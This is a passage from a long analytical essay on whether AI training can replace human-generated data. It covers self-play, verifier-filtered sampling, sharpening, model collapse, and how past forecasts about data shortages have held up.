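where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can remove noise or make a calculation feasible, but it can't "create information out of thin air", as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, explains.

A model that trains only on its own output is like someone copying a single witness's report. Suppose a coin has landed out of sight, and a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports heads. The report provides 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to know how the coin landed. Copying or summarising it a thousand times adds nothing, but a second, independent witness who is equally reliable raises the total to 0.74 bits.

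### Information from outside the model

The theorem says nothing against a loop that has a second witness. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, distinguish closed loops, in which a model learns only from its own output, from open ones, in which an outside signal S affects the training. If D is the original data and Z the trained model, the limit becomes

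I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; S | D).

The last term is what the signal adds to the data. In Go, the signal comes from the rules, which decide who won; in mathematics, from Lean's kernel; in robotics, from a physics engine; and in drug research, from an experiment. In a closed loop the term is zero, so each round can at best preserve what the model already knew. Li and colleagues explain model collapse this way.

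In an example from their own work, they trained a model to judge answers, using its earlier verdicts as training data. It became harsher in every round until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers stayed the same. The judge was changing with its own output, so it no longer provided an outside signal.

Generated data can also help because real learners have limited computing power. The rules of chess fit on a page and already determine perfect play, so someone with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains the same information as the original, but which a person can use only after decrypting it.

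In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) proposed a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They tested it on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a simple rule. They trained language models to predict the row after 48 steps. One rule produced repetitive patterns that contained little to learn, and the models learned them quickly. Another produced rows that looked random, and the models made no progress. On rows produced by a third rule, the models kept improving as training went on. The data took the same amount of computation to generate under all three rules, so computation can turn simple rules into useful training data, but it doesn't always.

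*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) defends the inequality but concedes that more computation gives better access to a fixed amount of information. More computation is enough for learning to play Go well, because the rules determine which moves are good. But it can't reveal which side of a corridor people keep to, or how a new drug binds, unless the model's physics is accurate enough to calculate the answer.

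### Generating and checking

Many successful loops generate many attempts and keep those that pass a check. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With a perfect checker, a model that is nearly always wrong can therefore collect correct solutions to most such problems and learn from them.

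Now suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 percent of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 are right, and 98 of the 9,800 wrong ones pass, so about 67 percent of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where the chance of success is 0.1 percent, only 10 attempts are right while about 100 wrong ones pass, so about 9 percent of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't help, because the proportion of right answers among those accepted stays the same. For 90 percent of accepted answers to be right, the checker could pass at most one in about 440 wrong answers on the easier problem, but only one in about 9,000 on the harder one. A loose checker therefore fails first on hard problems, which are the ones a model must learn from to extend what it can solve.

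Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived the general formula. If a system picks at random among accepted answers, its chance of being right after N attempts is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ),

where s is the chance that an attempt passes and a is the chance that it is right and passes. The ratio a/s is a ceiling that no number of attempts can exceed.

Real problems are less favourable than this calculation suggests. One small model solved mathematics problems 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 percent of them. Iyengar calculated 61 percent from the model's actual success rates, because the model almost never solved about a third of the problems. Different checkers also make the same mistakes. In one test, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges, so adding more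 judges would often have repeated the error.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same problem in programming. They took solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests and ran them on a much larger set of tests, which weaker models' solutions failed more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. Proof checkers don't impose this limit because, apart from bugs, they never accept a wrong proof.

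### Models that check their own answers

In some loops, the model judges its own answers, with no outside checker. This can help if a right answer is easier to recognise than to produce, as with a completed sudoku. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this advantage, called the generation–verification gap. In their main experiments, the gap is the accuracy of the answers a model rates highly minus the accuracy of all its answers. If 40 percent of all answers are right and 46 percent of the highly rated ones are, the gap is 6 percentage points.

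As a share of the remaining room for improvement, the gap grew with pre-training compute for some ways of judging answers. The smallest models mostly had no gap. On small sudokus, the largest Qwen2 model was right 8.8 percent of the time and gained 17 points by filtering its answers, while the three smaller versions gained nothing. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below 1 point at every size. When models trained repeatedly on answers they had approved, the gap almost vanished within two or three rounds, and their answers became less varied.

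Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts. They taught eight models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models could recognise a correct statement before they could produce it. The gap usually closed with more training. The two results may differ because Davidson and colleagues supplied the statements to check, whereas Song and colleagues had models check their own guesses, and a model may well judge its own wrong guess to be correct.

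### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can improve without outside information. The model may already be able to produce good answers but seldom do so, and training can make it produce them more often, a process called sharpening.

Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60 percent of the time and method B 40 percent. After A, it has ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete solution has a probability of 6 percent. After B, it continues in one particular way 90 percent of the time, so that solution has a probability of 36 percent. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it starts with A and ends with a 6 percent solution. Comparing the probabilities of complete solutions finds the 36 percent one, and sharpening trains the model to write it directly.

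Training a model on its own likeliest complete answers improves it only if those answers tend to be right and the model already produces them reasonably often. Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/q, where q is the probability of the likeliest answer, although a method that deliberately explores unlikely answers sometimes needs fewer. In their experiments with seven models and six tasks, picking the likeliest of 50 answers often beat choosing the likeliest word at each step.

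Later work found that sharpening alone brings limited gains. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared it with rewarding correct answers by training three small models on mathematics each way. Rewarding correct answers brought larger and more stable gains. One reason, according to *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), is that sharpening rewards the most frequent wrong answer on some harder problems.

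Researchers still disagree about how much of the progress from checkable rewards is sharpening, meaning that models become more reliable on problems they could already solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that training with these rewards raised a model's first-try accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent and the share of problems it solved within 256 tries from 94.5 to 96.9 percent. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a trained model also did better on the first try, but the same model without this training solved more problems within 64 tries. Neither experiment found many newly solvable problems.

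### Learnable information

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, a position paper, tried to explain why language models' self-play often stalls. A model in such a loop proposes tasks, solves them and checks the solutions. The paper argues that each round must contain more learnable information than the last, meaning structure that a learner of a given size and computing budget can pick up. Tasks that are too easy contain little of it, and tasks that are too hard look like noise. It proposes three remedies:

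- improve the proposer and checker along with the solver;
- let the model, or the time it spends reasoning, grow;
- have the system seek out new material from outside.

In small experiments with Absolute Zero's programming tasks, learnable information fluctuated sharply between rounds instead of rising. This fits the diagnosis, but Liu and colleagues didn't build a loop in which this information kept rising, so the remedies remain proposals. They acknowledge that few researchers have tested the measure and that learnable structure isn't always useful.

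In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related measure by running R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers and measured how much worse it predicted those from the next round. The difference reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a decline began in round 9. They report the same pattern for five other methods.

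Outside material seems to help. *SPICE* (2025) describes a loop that draws its questions from a large collection of documents, and reports that improvement stalled without the documents. *SCOPE* (2026) extends this to open-ended tasks by hiding the source document from the solver, which has to search for the information it needs. Both methods use existing text instead of new human labels.

### Comparing the cases

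| Goal | Data replaced | Source of correction | Human input left | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, chess and shogi | Expert games | Rules | Rules, program design | Full escape |
| StarCraft II, professional level | Some human games | Results against a league of programs | 971,000 games for AlphaStar, 105,000 to 121,000 for later programs | Partial escape |
| Dota 2, champion level | Human games | Results and rewarded events | Reward list, shopping rules, item statistics | Partial escape |
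| Minecraft diamonds, easier version | Demonstrations | Rewards from the game | List of 12 milestones | Full escape |
| Overcooked with people | Recordings of people | Score with varied partners | Game design | Full escape |
| Hanabi with people's agreed signals | Thousands of games | Score, written guide | Guide, text in pre-training | Partial escape |
| Diplomacy in English | None entirely | Results, closeness to human play | Games and messages | Held |
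| Single-protein structures | Some measurements | Measured structures, the model's confidence | Archive of measurements | Partial escape |
| Unfamiliar drug binding | Some measurements | Experiments, approximate physics | New measurements | Mostly held |
| Olympiad geometry | Proofs and practice problems | Deduction engine | Rules of deduction | Full escape |
| Proofs in Lean | Most formal proofs | Lean's kernel | Problems, library, text | Partial escape |
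| Walking and drone racing | Demonstrations | Corrected physics engine | Reward, brief measurements | Full escape |
| Driving in simulation | Recorded driving | Simulated traffic | Reward, simulator | Full escape |
| Handling objects | Some demonstrations | Real trials, simulation | Demonstrations, text | Partial escape |
| Pre-training language models | Some new text | Original pages | Human text | Partial escape |
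| Mathematics and programming after pre-training | Worked solutions | Known answers, tests | Problems, text in pre-training | Partial escape |

Four conditions seem to help machine learning do without human-generated data: trials that are easy to run in large numbers, an accurate simulator or checker, a reward the learner can reach, and a goal that doesn't depend on people's conventions. Go, chess, shogi and olympiad geometry met all four. Walking did too, after researchers used a few minutes of motor data to correct the simulator. These conditions were drawn from the same cases they are meant to explain, so a good fit is only weak evidence for them.

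StarCraft II and seven-player Diplomacy both have exact rules and are easy to run many times, but programs trained without human games had different problems in each. The small-scale StarCraft II program didn't find good play. The Diplomacy program did, but its play didn't suit human-like partners. More practice or better rewards might solve the first problem but not the second.

Engineers can sometimes make it easier for a system to earn rewards early in training. OpenAI did this in Dota 2 by rewarding a list of game events. Pre-training has the same effect for language models, which can solve some competition problems before reinforcement learning begins. This initial success rate may be much of what human text contributes to reinforcement learning.

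Researchers lack cheap trials and accurate simulators for drug binding and for handling objects. Li and colleagues expect this lack to be the general limit, with progress fastest where reliable checks already exist. But a simulator isn't necessary if real trials are quick enough. One four-legged robot learned to walk in an hour without one. Generated data can also work for tasks that depend on conventions, as in Overcooked, which has so few that a program can prepare for most of them.

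Protein structure prediction fits the pattern least well, because training on its own predictions made AlphaFold 2 more accurate even though it had no exact way to check them and each laboratory test took months. The first network had learned from measured structures to estimate how accurate its predictions were, and the second network, trained partly on those predictions, received less evidence than the first. Rephrased web pages are a similar case, since they add no facts but still make training more efficient. In both cases, generated data helped models learn more from existing human data.

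KataGo, by contrast, met all four conditions and became superhuman, yet amateurs could beat it with a trick. The rules of Go give the correct result for any finished game, but training on those results can correct a program's mistakes only in the kinds of position it encounters.

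## How well predictions based on data shortages have held up

Comparing what people predicted with what happened is a harder test than finding reasons, in hindsight, why a need for human data had to disappear. Each prediction has to be judged separately on whether the data was scarce and whether progress slowed as predicted, because a shortage can be real without slowing progress.

Many supposed needs for human data never led to a forecast. Go programmers used expert games, and driving companies recorded human drivers, because nothing else had worked as well. The closest thing to a forecast that AlphaGo Zero overturned was Tesauro's guess about self-play 22 years earlier. AlphaFold 2's developers never forecast that a lack of measured structures would stop them.

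Other shortages became publicly known along with a solution, as in the papers by Quinlan and by Trinh and colleagues. It would be unfair to count these as failed predictions, because the people who described the shortages already had solutions.

### Hand-labelled images

Computer vision once depended openly on labeled data. In 2009, Deng, Dong and colleagues presented *ImageNet*, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show. The team searched the web for each object's name and paid online workers to confirm which results contained it. The collection grew to 14 million images in about 22,000 categories. In 2012, a neural network trained on 1.2 million of them had an error rate of 15.3 percent in the ImageNet contest, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, and other researchers quickly adopted the approach.

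The textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) estimated that, as a rough rule at the time, a network needed about 5,000 labelled examples per category for acceptable results and at least 10 million in total to match human performance. With 5,000 examples for each of its 22,000 categories, ImageNet would need 110 million labels. At two seconds per label, that is about 61,000 hours of work, or some 30 people for a year, which a large company can afford. Labels were scarce mainly where only a specialist could supply them, as with medical scans.

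The textbook described the methods of its day and pointed to unlabelled images as a way forward. Three years later, He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a network without labels that did better than its ImageNet-trained counterpart on seven tests of finding and outlining objects. Meta's DINO models use a related method:

1. Cut several pieces from one photograph, some large and some small.
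2. Show the large pieces to a teacher network and all of them to a student network.
3. Adjust the student so that its output for one piece matches the teacher's output for another.
4. Set the teacher's weights to a running average of the student's recent weights.

To succeed, the student must learn that an ear and a whole dog belong together. Further adjustments keep both networks from giving every image the same output. Like AlphaFold 2's second network, the student learns from less evidence than its teacher had.

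Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) took this approach furthest in *DINOv3*, a 7-billion-parameter network trained on about 1.7 billion images without labels or captions. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output, which correctly classified 88.4 percent of ImageNet's test photographs. This was about one percentage point below the best models trained on captioned images, but DINOv3 was well ahead of those models at outlining objects.

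The escape from human data was only partial. People still took the photographs, and the researchers partly steered the selection towards images like those in existing collections. Networks can learn visual features without labels, but the classifier needed ImageNet's labels to name the objects in images, because a network can't learn from pictures alone that English speakers call an animal a dog. Labels remain important where people decide what counts as the right answer. For example, people and AI models together labelled the training images for SAM 3, a Meta model from November 2025 that outlines everything matching a short phrase.

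### The scored forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made one of the more detailed sceptical forecasts about text. In a mid-2024 post on the blog now called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that developers were already using all the readily available sources, and that YouTube would add little because its 150 billion minutes of video would yield far fewer usable tokens than the 15 trillion in Llama 3's training set. They doubted that developers were using, or could use, synthetic data to increase the volume of training text. They thought it meaningless to ask when data would "run out", since more is always available at a higher price. Growth might still stop suddenly, they wrote, as it had with processor clock speeds and airliners once manufacturers decided that further gains weren't worth the cost.

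| Who and when | Input in question | Was it scarce? | Did progress slow as predicted? | Delay before an escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro, 1995 | Expert games, if self-play failed in Go | No | No slowdown predicted | 22 years |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016 | Labelled images | In specialist fields | No slowdown predicted | 3 years, partial |
| DeepMind, 2019 | Prior knowledge of StarCraft II | No | No slowdown predicted | None after 7 years |
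| Guss and colleagues, 2019 | Minecraft demonstrations | No | No slowdown predicted | 4 years, easier version |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2019 | Data on human partners | No | No slowdown predicted | 2 years, in Overcooked |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | High-quality text | Partly | No | About 2 years, partial |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024 | High-quality text | Partly | No | Under 2 years, partial |
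| Sutskever, 2024 | Web text | Partly | Predicted a change of method, which was under way | Under 2 years, partial |
| Goldberg, 2025 | Robot data | Yes | Too early to say | About a year, partial |
| University of Oxford, 2026 | Measurements of drug binding | Yes | Explained past results | None yet for unfamiliar binding |

Few of these people forecast a slowdown. Villalobos and colleagues predicted one only if developers found neither new sources of data nor better ways to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor said scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left, or might already be over. Goldberg said only that robots would not improve as fast as chatbots had. The popular impression that many dire forecasts about data have failed rests on very few actual forecasts, and nearly all of those whose dates have arrived are about text.

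Some predictions based on data shortages have held up poorly. Within ten months of Narayanan and Kapoor's post, Meta's largest training set had more than doubled, though some of the growth came from images, and Arcee later generated nearly half of its training text. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against "mindless generation" has held up better, and Kang and colleagues' results support it. They were also right that something like self-play might be valuable in programming.

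*The Data Wall is Important*, a forum post, argues well that language models can't easily train on their own text, but it overlooks problems with checkable answers. It points out that a chess program can search for winning moves, while a language model's task is to predict human text, so training on text it made up amplifies its quirks. If a model overestimates how often people say "fiddle dee dee", models trained on its text will learn the same error. This is a fair description of model collapse, but when a problem has a checkable answer, a language model can learn from whether it got the answer right, much as a chess program learns from winning or losing.

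### Why a list of famous escapes misleads

Escapes from a supposed need for human data make news, and needs that hold usually don't, so counting remembered cases can overstate the escape rate. Suppose someone remembers eight cases in which experts thought human data necessary, and the need held in only two. That gives an escape rate of 75 percent. If people remember 90 percent of escapes but only 30 percent of holds, there were actually about 6.7 of each (6/0.9 and 2/0.3), and the true rate is about half. If they remember only 10 percent of holds, there were 20 holds, and the rate falls to 25 percent.

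Nobody has measured these percentages, but failed attempts are clearly less visible than successful ones. Few people outside the field have heard of NeuroGo or RLGO, which were early attempts at self-play in Go. Laboratories also have little reason to write up failed attempts to do without human data.

Older claims have also had more time to fail. If every claimed need had a 10 percent chance of disappearing in any given year, about 90 percent of claims would have failed after 22 years, but only 10 percent after one year. The older claims would look less sensible than the new ones even though all were equally weak. It is fairer to compare claims at the same age. Of the five statements in the table that are more than five years old, three met at least a partial counterexample within five years. The other two, the doubts about Go and StarCraft, did not.

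Some forecasts are worded too vaguely to score. Sutskever predicted the end of pre-training, and developers still pre-train on human text but handle it differently. Whether he was right depends on how much pre-training has to change to count as having ended.

The cases aren't independent, either. The same program escaped the need for human data in Go, chess and shogi, and AlphaProof descends from it. A sceptic can fairly count these as one discovery. But this also supports optimists, because a method that works in several fields is more likely to work in the next one than three unrelated methods would be.

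### Learning by doing

Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton accept the premise of the shortage forecasts in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They write that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the data that could improve a strong model, and that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing". They conclude that systems will learn mostly from their own experience and far surpass people.

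Silver and Sutton's case doesn't depend on how much text is left. Imitation can't supply a theorem or a technology that nobody has yet thought of. Human ratings don't solve this, because a rater who fails to see the merit of a new idea will mark it down. Silver and Sutton want rewards based on consequences, such as a user's resting heart rate, a student's exam results or the measured strength of a material. In their example, a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physics through spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would reason like Newton. People got past each stage by testing ideas against the world.

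In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton concede that earlier self-taught programs "did not leap the gap" from simulations to open-ended problems. They expect newer ones to do so because language models have general knowledge and can now operate computers. They add that a user might still choose the goal and report on the results, so that a little human data guides a great deal of independent learning.

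Narayanan and Kapoor, who also wrote the 2024 blog post, set out a rival view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AlphaZero needed little more than a description of chess and enough computing power, but argue that important real-world tasks are different when they are hard to simulate and mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars went through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. The loop took over two decades instead of a few hours because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

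They add that much of what organisations know is unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each company, and privacy rules restrict sharing. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies won't allow anyone to run as many of these as they like. Their claim is that systems will gain experience slowly, not that a stock of data will run out.

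The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan said that learning from the internet was over and AI now had to learn by doing, which is close to Silver and Sutton's view. They disagree about how long that learning takes. An AI fitness adviser that judges its plans after three months can complete four rounds of learning a year. With a million users, it would collect a million results per round, which might be plenty of data, but each round would still take three months.

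That matters less if a system learns more from each round. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less than Waymo's cars needed. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, told the magazine that AI would probably reach such efficiency quickly, and that "the market economy will find a way". On this view, self-driving took decades because the systems learned inefficiently. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* suggests that those who expect fast progress could also argue that a system that becomes extremely good at programming may acquire general skills that carry over to other work.

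In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discussed whether training on games, code and simulations might transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan said that significant transfer of this kind, or a truly convincing simulation, would count against his view. Some such evidence has since appeared. Language models have controlled a simulated humanoid without demonstrations, and AI agents have quickly become better at freelance projects. But these models owed much of their breadth to human text, so they are weaker evidence about what models can learn from practice in games. The bracket-sorting robots at Mercedes-Benz still needed weeks of preparation for one job.

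### The "growing chasm"

By November 2026, the disagreement had shifted from games to checkable tasks in general. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results and open-ended tasks. They had asked leading AI agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

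The argument has a plausible mechanism, since training rewards are easy to generate only where a computer can check the answer. Mathematics and programming therefore improve as fast as developers can buy computing power, while progress in work that depends on judgement requires human feedback or skills that transfer from other tasks. If so, forecasts that extrapolate from checkable tasks would be too optimistic about everything else, including research.

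METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found something similar that month. It measures the length of tasks models can complete by how long they take people, and its earlier results had shown this length doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), the updated results still showed exponential improvement in some abilities. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

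Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times those Google observed. If task lengths double every four months, a 33-fold shortfall amounts to a delay of about 20 months. Naam, a commentator, thinks the gap is widening, which would lengthen the delay.

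These results show a gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing, because the answer can depend on the measure. For example, if success on checkable tasks rises from 50 to 90 percent while success on open-ended tasks rises from 5 to 25 percent, the gap grows from 45 to 65 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 10 to under 4. Progress on the freelance projects, which are open-ended, has been rapid. The results for the research papers and METR's evaluation-design task each come from a single date, so repeating those tests with newer models would help show whether the gap is growing.

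### Predictions of easy escape

People who expected machines to quickly do without human data have also been wrong. In September 2014, Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, bet his colleague Jitendra Malik a gelato that within a year some method would match R-CNN, then a leading program for finding objects in photographs, without any extra human labels for pre-training. Efros lost, but learning without labels did overtake learning with them on comparable tests several years later, in 2019.

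The success of game-playing programs raised similar hopes. Quanta Magazine (2018) reported that research teams such as DeepMind's hoped to apply similar methods to real-world problems. When *Science* published the AlphaZero paper that December, Scientific American suggested drug development, mathematics and the design of materials as eventual uses. The three have gone differently:

- **Mathematics.** AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the olympiad in 2024, together with AlphaGeometry 2, between five and six years later.
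- **Materials.** Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, had a program propose crystals, checked them with quantum-mechanical calculations and trained it on the results. It found about 380,000 new crystals that should be stable, though a calculation can't establish that a material is useful.
- **Drug development.** The largest advance came from AlphaFold, which still depended on laboratory measurements.

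Neither article gave a date, so the hopes can't count as failed forecasts. They were right about mathematics and much less so about drugs.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that full self-driving would be ready by 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota’s Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until October 2020, and then only in part of the Phoenix area. Brin wasn't relying on self-play, but his forecast shows how far a working prototype can be from a dependable product. OpenAI's robot hand is a similar case, since simulation has still not replaced demonstrations for handling most objects.

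In April 2025, Silver and Sutton called the transition to learning from experience "imminent". Results in mathematics over the following twenty months support their forecast, but in other fields the leading models still begin with human text, and companies still pay large sums for expert work. Like Sutskever, they didn't specify when experience should dominate or what share of training it should make up, which weakens their forecast.

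### Where the limit moves

Replacing human data usually means generating something else, which also takes resources. Epoch's forecasts of a text shortage are well known, but the group has also studied which input would run short first. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how large a training run each of four inputs would allow by 2030.

| Input | Largest training run by 2030 |
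|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ operations |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ operations |
| Communication delays between chips | 3 × 10³¹ operations |

The smallest figure sets the limit, so in these central estimates power would stop growth before data did. The data estimate is higher here than in forecasts about text because it includes images and video. It is also very uncertain, ranging from 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations, and at the low end data would be the tightest constraint. Comparing inputs is useful because a real shortage of text can make no difference if developers run out of electricity first.

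Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks makes progress depend more on computing power and less on human-generated data. Josh You (2025), also at Epoch, argued in *How far can reasoning models scale?* that early progress could be so fast partly because developers had been using little computing power for this kind of training. They could multiply that amount by ten every few months until it approached the total they used for all training. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total.

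It also requires training environments, which are simulated workplaces or problems with a built-in reward. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for AI developers, told Transformer that the work is "heavily bottlenecked by human expertise". For example, to train a model to resist attacks hidden in the text it reads, he needs experts at devising such attacks, and there are few. Because his company sells this expertise, he has a reason to stress its scarcity, but he also has first-hand knowledge of it. One environment can provide a great many practice attempts, so an hour of an expert's time supports more training than it would if spent writing demonstrations.

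According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on computing power. Some people guess that about a fifth of that computing power goes to generating data. Davidson expects that AI will eventually build most of the training environments itself. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts this would happen fast enough to allow an explosive acceleration. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, gathering enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and such delays would add up to years.

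Money can buy more chips and hire or train experts, but it does much less to speed up trials that need time to produce results. Both sides in Transformer's account largely accept that even a very capable AI would have to wait for some experiments, and showing that a drug slows ageing might take 60 years.
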